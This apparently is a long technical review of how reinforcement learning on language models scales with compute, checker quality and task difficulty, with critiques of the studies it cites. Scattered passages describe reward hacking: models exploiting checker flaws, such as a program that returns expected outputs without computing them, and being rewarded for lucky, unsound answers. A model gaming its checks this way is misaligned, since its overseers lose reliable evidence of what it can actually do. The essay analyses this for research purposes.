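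The estimate of 3 bits per token is probably too high for pretraining. Ord checks it against GPT-4, assuming about 10^12 parameters, with 3 × 10^13 bits of storage, and 10^13 training tokens. The network could then store 3 bits per token, but only if it can use all of its storage. Thinking Machines cites earlier work that found networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, which would be 0.2 bits per token. The gap for 10,000-token attempts would then shrink from a factor of 30,000 to about 2,000, which is still large.

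Ord adds that these figures are upper limits, that a checker could give partial credit, and that some pieces of information are worth much more than others. His best guess is that reinforcement learning works anyway because it teaches narrow skills in depth, whereas pretraining teaches thousands of topics at once. He therefore expects newer models to show fewer abilities that their developers didn't specifically train. If he is right, the low information rate limits how many tasks a developer can cover more than it limits whether a model can learn any one of them.

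### Patel's middle band

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel splits the comparison into two factors:

bits per unit of compute = samples per unit of compute × bits per sample

The length of attempts affects the first factor. Patel analyzes the second, using single-token answers for simplicity. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a pass rate of about one in 100,000. The model gains 16.6 bits of information if a trainer shows it the correct token, but an average of 0.00018 bits if a checker only marks its guess right or wrong.

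Patel then argues that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute, so the pass rate belongs on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, reinforcement learning is efficient only in a narrow band of pass rates. An attempt provides at least half a bit of information when the pass rate is between about 11% and 89%. That range covers less than one of the six tenfold steps from one in a million to certainty. In Patel's view, this explains why reinforcement learning needs a well-pretrained model and benefits from tasks that get harder as the model improves. Patel also uses it to explain why self-play succeeds, since a system playing against a copy of itself wins about half the time.

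Supervised learning gives at least as much information per sample as reinforcement learning, because anyone who knows the correct answer can work out whether a given guess passes. Patel gets this wrong for p above one half by giving supervised learning log2(1/p) bits per sample and reinforcement learning H(p), which is larger in that range. The formula log2(1/p) covers only the case where the answer the model favoured is correct, and leaves out the more surprising cases where another answer is correct.

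A fair average of the information gained depends on how many answers are possible. With two equally likely answers, supervised learning and a pass/fail check both provide 1 bit, because a failed guess reveals the other answer. With four, supervised learning provides 2 bits and the check provides 0.81 bits. With 100,000, the figures are 16.6 bits and 0.00018 bits. This correction removes reinforcement learning's supposed advantage at high pass rates but not its large disadvantage at low ones, so Patel's middle band still holds.

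His logarithmic scale is less well supported. Published scaling laws mostly describe how a model's prediction error falls with compute, which doesn't imply that every tenfold rise in the pass rate takes the same increase in compute. A training set also contains tasks with many different pass rates. A model that learns almost nothing from one task may be in the middle of the band on another, and Huang and colleagues' results on mixed task lengths show how progress on the easier task can bring the harder one into the band. The band describes what a model can learn from now, which may change as it trains.

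### A higher price or a flatter curve

The argument from compute would still hold if reinforcement learning had a constant disadvantage, however large. Suppose performance rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, and reinforcement learning always needs 10,000 times as much compute per bit as pretraining. Reinforcement learning would then need 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same performance, but each further gain would take the same proportional increase in compute as in pretraining.

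Ord met this objection after he used the low information rate to help explain a different finding. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he reads OpenAI's performance curves as showing that training compute must grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in the compute a model uses when answering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data thin. Ord accepted that a constant amount of compute per bit can't flatten a curve, but replied that the amount grows during training because attempts get longer.

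Ord's example was DeepSeek's training run, in which the average attempt grew roughly linearly from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over about 8,000 steps. If length rises in proportion to the number of steps completed, total compute rises with the square of that number, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If performance depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, it rises half as fast with compute as it would if attempts stayed the same length. Ord offered this tentatively and thought it explained only part of the poor scaling. A developer could limit the length of attempts, but this might exclude tasks that need long ones.

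When tasks get harder, the lower pass rate usually raises the cost per bit more than the longer attempts do. The cost per bit is the cost of an attempt divided by H(p). For the model that gets 90% of steps right, going from a 100-step task to a 300-step task makes a full attempt about three times as long and the pass rate 1.4 billion times lower. Ord's reply shows that the cost per bit can rise during training, but the rise that would exhaust a trillion-dollar budget comes from the pass rate.

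### How much a few bits can do

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts, which Thinking Machines counts as at most 5.3 million bits. At Ord's rate of 3 bits per token, pretraining provides that much information in fewer than two million tokens, or roughly a dozen novels. Yet the model's AIME 2024 score rose fivefold over those attempts, and pretraining on a dozen more novels would be very unlikely to produce that gain. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to how much a model will improve unless we also consider what the bits are about.

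The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers an explanation that it labels speculative. Most of the information in pretraining is about which words people happen to use, and little of it bears on whether a model can solve a particular problem, whereas a reward is only about success. The post also points out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a correction at every token. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information in them is that the attempt passed. Simple imitation also discards the failures.

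Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea more directly in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They reasoned that over many fresh attempts, features that help will appear more often among the successes, while irrelevant features will average out. A model trained on a single demonstration can't separate the two, so it has to learn both. If so, reinforcement learning should need much less capacity than training on demonstrations to store what the model learns. They froze a model with about 7 billion parameters and trained only a handful of numbers that adjust its existing weights.

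Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Training the same number with supervised learning raised it to 83%. The 76% starting point calls for some caution, because the paper also lists the untrained model at 88.2% in a different setup, and much of the gain may have come from adapting to the test's format. The results on harder problems are more persuasive. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 196 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 53.2%, and training the whole model raised it to 55.2%. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that this family of models may have been pretrained on similar problems, in which case a few bytes might be enough to bring out what the model had already learned.

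A small update can still be hard to find. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) compressed what a 4-billion-parameter model had learned through RLVR into a few kilobytes, and proved that the compressed version would beat the base model on new questions of the same kind. The researchers first trained a teacher with no limit on the size of its update, then trained a small student to learn from it token by token. Training the small student directly on rewards instead lowered the guaranteed accuracy by about 15% on average.

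One bit per attempt can also build up into detailed knowledge about individual steps. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) treats each token as changing the attempt's chance of success. If a model faces eight equally likely answers and a line of reasoning eliminates four wrong ones, its chance of success rises from one in eight to one in four, and that line contributes one bit. The paper proves that policy-gradient training gives more credit on average to tokens that raise this chance more. Over many attempts, a useless detour also appears in failures, so the credit it gets from successes cancels out. This requires enough successes and failures to compare, and a task with a tiny pass rate produces too few successes.

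In the parity experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues, each round of training doubles the odds of a worked response. A doubling is one bit of change, so nine bits, over nine rounds, are enough to make a rare method the usual one. Those bits only make the model choose the method more often, and they contain almost none of the method itself, which the model learned in pretraining.

This answers Ord's comparison when the model already has a useful strategy and passes often enough to strengthen it, but it doesn't help much when success is rare. A 128-bit key contains less information than nine random tokens from a 100,000-token vocabulary, but a first guess at the key provides about 4 × 10^−37 bits. The post on information-theoretic inefficiency accepts this limit too. It says reinforcement learning works when the model needs to change by relatively few bits and already has a reasonable pass rate,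 and that mid-training exists largely to bring models to that point.

### A hierarchy of learnability

Zhao (2026) argues in *Why Code, Why Now* that the ceiling on progress depends less on model size than on whether a task's feedback allows learning at all. He sorts feedback into five levels.

| Level | Feedback | What the learner faces | Predicted result of scaling | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
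| 0 | None | Competing explanations fit every possible observation | Impossible | Deciding whether any given program will ever stop |
| 1 | Adversarial | The target moves in response to learning | Unstable | Gaming a ranking algorithm |
| 2 | Noisy | Each observation is partly random | Depends on the data | Spam detection |
| 3 | Indirect | Evidence can expose errors but never confirm success | Converges without confirmation | Program testing |
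| 4 | Direct | A checker gives an immediate, exact verdict on every output | Predictable | Formal proof verification |

Zhao uses this scheme to explain why models learned to write code more easily than most reinforcement-learning tasks. Programming languages have strict rules, so every valid program is precise evidence about those rules. Many errors have a definite location, such as a line where a number appears in place of text. Programs also consist of reusable parts. For example, a sorting function works the same way in a web server as in a spreadsheet. A model that learns from millions of existing programs gets this evidence at every token. In Zhao's terms, this is a Level 3 problem with Level 4 tools, because developers can use compilers and tests to filter the training data.

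Reinforcement learning on code can use the same tools, but it usually reduces their output to one score. Zhao says such a score shows that a program failed without showing where or why. This argument explains well why supervised learning on code is efficient, and it agrees with the entropy calculation, but it is less convincing about what reinforcement learning can't do. A model that runs its program during an attempt can read the error message and fix the fault before the checker scores the program. This raises the pass rate, although the update still carries only about one bit.

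Zhao places most reinforcement-learning tasks at Level 1, partly because the learner's changing behaviour changes the data it sees, and partly because learners exploit flaws in the reward. With an exact proof checker, the attempts still change during training, but the verdict on any given proof does not. By Zhao's description, a task with such a checker belongs at Level 4, where he says no information-theoretic obstacle remains and scaling is predictable. Guessing an encryption key also belongs there. The hierarchy doesn't consider how often the learner succeeds, only the quality of the verdict, so it can't distinguish checkable tasks that are learnable from those that aren't.

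The formal part of the paper doesn't establish a limit that holds regardless of compute either. It uses a standard definition of learnability, under which a learner must reach any chosen accuracy, with high probability, from a reasonable number of examples, whatever distribution they come from. Zhao's example of a computable but unlearnable task is the AES cipher. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn to imitate the cipher from examples without the key. He notes that this gap between what is computable and what is learnable disappears if computation is unlimited. The result therefore supports a claim about how fast the required compute grows, which the key-guessing example also shows.

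A second argument concerns the VC dimension of a set of rules, which is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. The number of examples a learner needs grows in proportion to this dimension. The VC dimension of the set of all computable rules is infinite, so no finite number of examples can guarantee learning in the worst case. This result holds however much compute a developer has. But it applies to a learner that must handle any computable rule and any distribution of data, and Zhao concedes that real data are far more structured and that "worst-case unlearnability" doesn't imply practical unlearnability.

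He does not prove his stronger claim that larger models and longer training make matters worse on tasks with hostile feedback. He supports it mainly with a finding that language models' attempts become less varied during reinforcement learning. Six entries in his reference list have "PLACEHOLDER" in place of author names, including the one he cites for the claim that exploiting the reward is the default outcome.

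## Controlled experiments: more compute with the same tasks and checkers

Theory can show how bad the worst case is, but not how close real training comes to it. Researchers can test the narrow reading of "compute alone" by training for longer or drawing more attempts while changing nothing else. The results are quite different when researchers average over many problems than when they follow individual hard ones.

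### A curve with a ceiling

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to measure how performance grows with reinforcement-learning compute. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of 1,000 held-out problems 16 times. Extra compute was spent repeating the same training problems, so the design is close to the narrow reading.

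The average pass rate on the 1,000 problems roughly followed this formula:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on training so far, and R(C) is the average pass rate at that point. R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches, so A − R0 is the largest possible gain. Cmid is the compute needed for half of that gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

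When B = 1, training with ten times Cmid yields 1/(1 + 1/10), or 91%, of the possible gain. A hundred times Cmid yields 99%, and a thousand times yields 99.9%. If a model starts at a pass rate of 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.61, those amounts of compute would raise its pass rate to about 0.582, 0.607 and 0.610. A larger B gets the model close to the ceiling with less compute (at B = 2, ten times Cmid is enough for 99% of the gain), but it doesn't raise the ceiling.

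The starting rate in that example is invented, but 0.61 is the ceiling that Khatri and colleagues estimated for the 8-billion-parameter model under their best recipe. If the formula holds, that model would still fail 39% of its attempts at the held-out problems even with unlimited compute. They left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fits to make them more stable, so the formula doesn't cover the start of training, which matters most for a task on which the model almost never succeeds.

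The ceiling also depends on how the developer trains the model.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| A different loss function (the rule that turns advantages into parameter changes) | Much higher ceiling |
| 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Larger batches | Higher ceiling, slower progress at first |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower progress at first |
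| A larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Less idle time between generating attempts and training on them | Similar ceiling, reached with less compute |
| A different way of normalizing advantages | Little change |

The most striking change is to the arithmetic. One program generates the attempts and another trains on them, and small rounding differences between the two disturb the training. A developer could have spent any amount of money on more training without getting past 0.52, but fixing the arithmetic costs almost nothing. So a plateau doesn't prove that the model can't learn to solve the remaining problems.

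Larger batches and longer answers raised the ceiling, which matters for the narrow reading because they need only compute. The larger model, Llama-4 Scout, falls under the broad reading. It overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with one sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, but this comparison leaves out the extra compute needed to pretrain it.

In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn that a better score may reflect a higher ceiling, better efficiency or only a change in how it was measured. These are hard to tell apart even within one study. After Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices, they undid them one at a time, and most of the resulting versions reached about the same ceiling. Several of the choices probably fix the same weaknesses, so each seems to matter less once the others are in place.

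When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, the formula closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For Llama-4 Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. These are good results for a method that had little predictive theory, but the forecasts cover only a two- to threefold increase in compute.

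### A line without a ceiling

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, say that the plateau usually comes so late that most training runs never get near it. They compare the formula above, which they call log-sigmoid, with a simpler log-linear law:

R(C) = R0 + b × log(C/Cref)

Here Cref is a reference amount of compute, R0 is the score at that amount, and b sets how many points the score gains each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, so every tenfold increase adds the same number of points. Cheng and colleagues list several sources for this law, including *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) and Meta's account of how it trained its Muse Spark model. The law can't hold forever, since a pass rate can't exceed 100%, but it doesn't predict when the gains will stop.

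The two laws are hard to tell apart. An example is a log-sigmoid curve with B = 1 and the straight line that matches its height and slope at Cmid.

| Compute | Share of the possible gain, log-sigmoid | Same share, log-linear |
|---|---|---|
| Cmid | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × Cmid | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| 10 × Cmid | 91% | 108% |
| 100 × Cmid | 99% | 165% |

After a doubling of compute, the two predictions differ by less than one percent of the possible gain, a difference too small to detect in the noise of an ordinary training run. After a hundredfold increase, one law predicts that progress has nearly stopped, while the other predicts gains far above the supposed ceiling.

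Cheng and colleagues tested both laws on Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model. They trained one copy on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted the curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. The copy also trained on code levelled off on several benchmarks and on the overall average, as the log-sigmoid law predicted. Forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning benchmarks than for mathematics.

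So these studies report no test of either law beyond about three times the compute used to fit it. The wider debate often concerns budgets hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, where choosing between the laws is mostly a guess.

Cheng and colleagues also propose a reason why both laws fit. In their model, reinforcement learning shifts probability among strategies that the base model already has, and either curve approximates this shift well over a limited range. They calculate that the error stays below 1% if the fitted range spans no more than 30% in the probability of choosing a valid strategy. A good fit over a short range is therefore weak evidence about the curve well beyond that range. The derivation assumes a single training prompt and a fixed set of strategies, so it can't show whether long training would add new ones.

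Even under the more optimistic law, if each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points, going from 50% to 90% takes 10,000 times as much compute. A developer could keep improving the model for longer than under the log-sigmoid law, but each additional ten points would take nearly ten times as much compute as all the earlier gains combined.

### What an average leaves out

The tasks in dispute barely affect these curves. If training raised the pass rate on ten of the 1,000 held-out problems from one in a million to one in a thousand, the average would rise by 0.00001, far below the margin of error of 0.02.

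Pass@k with a large k captures more of this change. Cheng and colleagues gave their models 1,024 attempts at each problem. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the single-attempt pass rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. This supports the optimists' hope that skills learned on some tasks raise the pass rate on harder ones, even in other subjects. On AIME 2024, the same training raised the single-attempt pass rate but reduced the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. The model became more reliable on problems it could often solve, but no longer solved some that it had solved only rarely.

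They explain both outcomes by training's tendency to favour strategies that work on the training problems. If these include a rare strategy that BoxNet needs, coverage there grows, while a strategy that only a few AIME problems need may disappear. On 240 questions, the trained model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from the base model's 3.24. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This isn't good evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses once in a hundred attempts would be missing from a sample of 16 about 85% of the time.

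### Hard problems that stay hard

Averages also can't show why a particular problem fails to improve. Chen and colleagues tracked problems individually, so they could examine whether a few successes are enough for learning to start. They call a hard problem unlearnable if it yields some correct attempts during training but its pass rate stays below 10%.

| Model | Learned in all three runs | Unlearnable in all three runs | No correct attempt in at least one run | Outcome varied between runs |
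|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% | 21.9% |

The percentages are shares of each model's hard problems, and the last column is the remainder. The paper's figure of about half of the rewarded hard problems being unlearnable is based only on the "learned" and "unlearnable" columns. If the problems whose outcome varied are also counted, between 32% and 39% of the hard problems that yielded correct attempts in every run were unlearnable every time. That is still a large share, but the varying outcomes suggest that chance plays a considerable part in whether a problem is learned.

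Sampling more attempts would mainly help with problems that had no correct attempt, which were nearly half of the hard problems for Qwen2.5-3B. It would produce correct attempts for some of them, but the "unlearnable" column shows that a model doesn't always learn to solve a problem from its correct attempts.

Chen and colleagues tested whether some problems are unlearnable because each update includes too few correct attempts. They drew 32 attempts per problem and kept eight, always one correct and seven wrong. If the 32 contained no correct attempt, they reused one from earlier in training, at most twice. This gave learnable and unlearnable problems the same number of correct attempts per update. Performance on the learnable problems still improved, though more slowly than before, but performance on the unlearnable ones still didn't.

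Drawing 64 attempts per problem also failed to make the problems learnable, although the extra compute produced more successes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B only on the unlearnable problems in that experiment, so it had no chance to learn from easier ones, but the original runs included easier problems and also failed.

Supervised learning didn't help with the unlearnable problems either. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 800 correct solutions, 200 of them to unlearnable problems. The small model trained directly on these and improved only on the easy and learnable problems. Each solution gave the model a target at every token, so the low information content of pass/fail rewards is a less likely explanation for the failure. However, 800 solutions is a small set, and a model with half a billion parameters may lack the capacity for some of the problems.

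Next they tested whether GRPO's cap on update size and its penalty for drifting from the reference model were suppressing learning, which could happen if the correct attempts were unusually improbable. Correct attempts at unlearnable problems were about as probable as those at other problems and reached the cap about as often. Loosening the cap or removing the penalty made no difference. They also found little sign that the updates from wrong attempts cancelled those from correct ones.

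Adding similar problems changes the training tasks, so it goes beyond the narrow reading. GPT-5 wrote five variants of each unlearnable problem and split each problem into subproblems, and a second AI model checked the answers. The small model learned the subproblems faster than it had learned the ordinary learnable problems. It made only slight progress on the original problems after 60 steps, and by then its pass@16 on validation problems was already falling, so it had probably begun to memorize.

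One of the original problems asks for the positive integer x that satisfies x(x + 1)(x + 2)(x + 3) + 1 = 379². A variant replaces 379² with 991². Both can be solved by noticing that the left side equals (x² + 3x + 1)², which gives x = 18 for the original and x = 30 for the variant. To a person these are practically the same exercise, but the model needed quite different parameter changes to get better at them.

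Chen and colleagues measured this with gradient similarity. For each problem, they computed the direction of parameter change that would make the model's correct attempts more likely. They compared these directions for pairs of problems on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Easy problems scored above 0.7 with each other in the Qwen model. Unlearnable problems had low scores with every group, including other unlearnable problems. The original and variants in the example above scored 0.30.

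This would explain why practice on other problems doesn't help. A training step that improves the model on an easy problem also improves it on other easy problems, but does little for an isolated one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents the unlearnable problems badly and that reinforcement learning can't repair this. The evidence is a correlation, so the low similarity could be a symptom of something else, and noise could account for part of it. With 1,000 attempts per problem, a 50% pass rate gives about 500 correct attempts to average over, while a 1% pass rate gives about ten. But noise doesn't readily explain the difference between learnable and unlearnable problems, since both started with pass rates below 10%.

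Their other evidence is that an AI grader gave the reasoning in correct attempts lower marks on unlearnable problems than on learnable ones, and that the gap widened during training. One problem asks for the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and no coordinate is negative. The answer is 32, because the region is a prism with a triangular base of area 8 and a height of 4. The model instead described the region as a square of area 256, multiplied by one eighth without justification, and also got 32.

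Rewarding that attempt teaches the model nothing about volumes. Rewarding the lucky successes in the list-of-moves task that Huang and colleagues analysed has the same effect. If many successes on unlearnable problems are lucky, the model's rate of sound solutions is well below its measured pass rate. Some of these problems would then be ordinary rare-success problems. A developer might still solve those with many more attempts, but only if the checker could distinguish sound solutions from lucky ones.

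But all three models were small. A larger model might represent the same problems well and learn them without difficulty, as Llama-4 Scout's higher ceiling suggests.

### Checkers that make mistakes

Real checkers make mistakes, as when an answer key accepts a lucky 32. They may accept wrong answers (false accepts) or reject right ones (false rejects). If more compute can make up for these mistakes, developers can use cheap, imperfect checkers on many more tasks.

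Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, developed a theory that says it can. Let f be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects, and assume that these errors happen at random. The theory depends on one number:

J = 1 − f − m

A perfect checker has J = 1. A checker that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has J = 0, and one that favours wrong answers has a negative J. If w is the probability that an attempt is wrong, then under GRPO with very many attempts, w changes at the rate

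dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [w(1 − w)]²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the scores that the checker gives. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. When J is above zero, w falls towards zero and the model ends up just as accurate as it would with a perfect checker. When J is zero, training has no direction, and when J is negative, the model gets worse. Errors that leave J above zero therefore affect the speed of learning but not where it ends. Rad and colleagues estimate that at J = 0.5 training takes roughly twice as many steps. The theory also requires that the model sometimes succeeds at the start, because w stays at 1 if it begins there.

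They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and randomly flipping some of the checker's verdicts. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
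| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. Remarkably, the model still learned something when the checker accepted 70% of wrong programs. The claim about the end point remains open because the models with noisy checkers were still behind after 1,410 steps. Rad and colleagues say they take no position on where the curves would finish.

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, set out to measure how much compute it takes to close that gap. They trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and varied both error rates from 0 to 50%. For each combination they drew 8, 16 or 32 attempts per problem, which made 108 runs for each model. A perfect checker measured the final accuracy. For the larger model, the results fitted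 this equation, where r is the number of attempts per problem:

accuracy = 0.508 + 0.0344 log2(r) + 0.565f + 0.577m − 0.936f² − 1.052m² − 1.978fm

More attempts helped at every error level but didn't remove the gap. Each doubling of the number of attempts, r, adds 3.4 points of accuracy. If the checker makes both kinds of error 40% of the time, the equation predicts a loss of about 18 points. Recovering that loss would take a little over five doublings, or about 36 times as many attempts, assuming the trend continues beyond the two doublings covered in the main experiment.

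Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that compute can't stand in for a good checker, but the results in their appendix suggest a milder conclusion. The larger model was more accurate with 64 attempts and a checker with a 30% rate of both kinds of error than with 4 attempts and a perfect checker. The extra attempts more than made up for quite a bad checker, although a developer with a perfect checker could also use 64 attempts and do better still.

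The experiment also doesn't quite test the theory of Rad and colleagues, which predicts what happens after enough training steps. Mitsuhashi and colleagues increased the number of attempts per step and made only one pass over the problems. They stopped there because the training reward had levelled off, but they also report that models with very noisy checkers took considerably more steps to reach their final accuracy. Their training also included a penalty for drifting from the base model. Rad and colleagues had already shown that, with such a penalty, training settles where reward and penalty balance, at a point that depends on J. Their theory therefore predicts some lasting gap under these conditions.

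The two experiments seem to disagree about which kind of error is worse. Rad and colleagues found that false accepts did more harm, while Mitsuhashi and colleagues say false rejects do. A false reject can remove the only success in a group, leaving GRPO with nothing to learn from. If a model has a 5% pass rate, 34% of groups of eight contain a success, but only 18% still do after the checker rejects half of the right answers. *TinyV* (2025) found the same effect with a real checker, where correcting false rejects reduced the number of groups marked entirely wrong, especially early in training. Mitsuhashi and colleagues think false accepts may do some good, because a little randomness in the rewards can keep the model from settling too early.

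Their numbers support this only weakly. According to the equation, the best rate of false accepts on its own adds 8.5 points of accuracy and the best rate of false rejects adds 7.9, a small difference. Neither gain is very believable, since the measured accuracies generally fell as errors increased, and the equation probably fits badly where errors are rare. In the smaller model's equation, false accepts are the more harmful error. Each setting also had only one run.

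The formula from *Rate or Fate?* may reconcile these results, because σ depends on the pass rate. The table gives the slowdown the formula implies for two checkers, both with J = 0.5.

| Pass rate | Checker rejects half of right answers | Checker accepts half of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 times slower | 10 times slower |
| 10% | 1.5 times slower | 3.3 times slower |
| 50% | 1.7 times slower | 1.7 times slower |
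| 90% | 3.3 times slower | 1.5 times slower |
| 99% | 10 times slower | 1.4 times slower |

When most attempts fail, false accepts can outnumber the few real successes, so they should do more harm than false rejects. The reverse should hold when most attempts succeed, because false rejects can then outnumber the few real failures. The Python model solved about one problem in eight at the start, and false accepts did hurt it more. With a good checker, the larger GSM8K model reached an accuracy above 60%, where false rejects should matter more, while the smaller one was mostly below 50%. These results fit the explanation, but they come from single runs and could also be luck.

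False accepts are the main danger for tasks that a model almost never solves. At a pass rate of one in a million, a checker that accepts one wrong answer in a thousand rewards about a thousand wrong attempts for every right one. J is still 0.999, so the theory predicts eventual success, but by the formula, learning is about 32 times slower, on tasks that already need an enormous number of attempts. Exact checkers, such as proof-checking software, are therefore most useful on the hardest tasks.

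The theory also assumes that the checker's errors are random, but often they aren't. Suppose a checker always accepts one kind of wrong program, perhaps one that returns the expected outputs without computing them. The checker's overall J may still be close to 1, but during training this program gets the same reward as a correct one. Rad and colleagues prove that when several kinds of answer get the same reward, GRPO gradually concentrates on whichever was most common at the start. On a very hard task, the trick is likely to start out more common than the solution, and more compute would then only make the model use it more.

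According to *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), later work shows that systematic false accepts can lead to anything from an early plateau to collapse, depending on the pattern of errors rather than their overall rate. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied this kind of error on arithmetic problems. It used a difficulty at which models started with a reward of about 0.2 and reached 0.9 with a clean checker, so a failure to reach 0.9 could be attributed to the checker rather than to the difficulty of the problems.

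False accepts from real test suites seem less dramatic. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment, with predictions fixed in advance, on programming tests that let some wrong programs through. Training didn't increase the share of wrongly accepted programs. But in two of the three families of experiments, that share stayed flat instead of falling toward zero as the theory predicts, even when training ran twice as long. Nearly half of the wrongly given reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could have identified beforehand.

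Developers can compensate for random errors without much extra compute. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) estimates the checker's error rates during training and corrects the updates accordingly, and the results nearly match training without noise. The corrections also worked under some kinds of error that violated the method's assumptions. But an estimated error rate doesn't identify which accepted programs are wrong. If a model has found a trick that always passes, someone has to notice it and improve the tests.

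## Controlled experiments: changing the feedback, the order of tasks or the starting model

Models fail to learn some hard problems even with more attempts at the same tasks, so researchers have tried giving credit for partial success, putting easier tasks first, showing the model the checker's error messages, and starting from a better model. How much these changes matter depends partly on what RLVR does to a model, which is disputed.

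### Does RLVR teach a model anything new?

Yue and colleagues (2025) started the dispute by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after RLVR. According to *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025), the trained model's advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew, and the original model had caught up by about 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model quicker to find answers it could already find, but adds no new abilities. Chen and colleagues describe the study as the first to show that pass@k gets worse after reinforcement learning.

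Training can easily raise a model's average success rate on single attempts while lowering its average pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 1%, and training raises the first rate to 80% but cuts the second to 0.01%. The average single-attempt success rate rises from 3% to 40%, while the average pass@128 falls from 86% to 51%.

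If Yue and colleagues are right in general, RLVR mostly reduces the number of attempts needed to find a correct answer. A developer with a checker could get the same answers by sampling the base model many times and keeping whatever passes. RLVR would achieve nothing on a task the base model practically never solves.

But pass@128 can't distinguish an ability that is missing from one that is very rare. A base model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts has a 0.13% chance of solving it within 128. If training raises its pass rate to one in a hundred, that chance becomes 72%. Researchers could disagree about whether this is a new ability or one the base model had all along. The disagreement hardly matters to a developer who pays by the attempt, because successes are now a thousand times cheaper.

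Longer runs on unchanged tasks give little support to the idea that the early experiments stopped training too soon. Motwani and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on single GSM8K problems for 200 steps, then tested it on pairs of linked problems, where it scored 39%. A copy trained on single problems with several times as much compute scored 37%. Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the model ProRL-1.5B-v2 for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) report that another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average score on six benchmarks by only 0.49 points. These are average scores, though, so they could hide improvements on very hard problems.

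Sun and colleagues (2025) studied tasks for which the model's pass@k was zero at the start. Chen and colleagues report that Sun's team found models could still learn such tasks if the reward was fine-grained enough. This fits how GRPO works, since it can learn from a group of failures if their scores differ. A measured pass@k of zero also doesn't prove that the model can never solve the task, because a model with a 1% pass rate has a 28% chance of failing all of 128 attempts.

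Later evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2026), who argue from theory and experiments that language models can't discover entirely original solutions this way. They also cite Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that models learn single skills through supervised learning and learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. Both could be true, since a new combination of old skills may solve a task that no single skill could.

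### Partial credit for unfinished work

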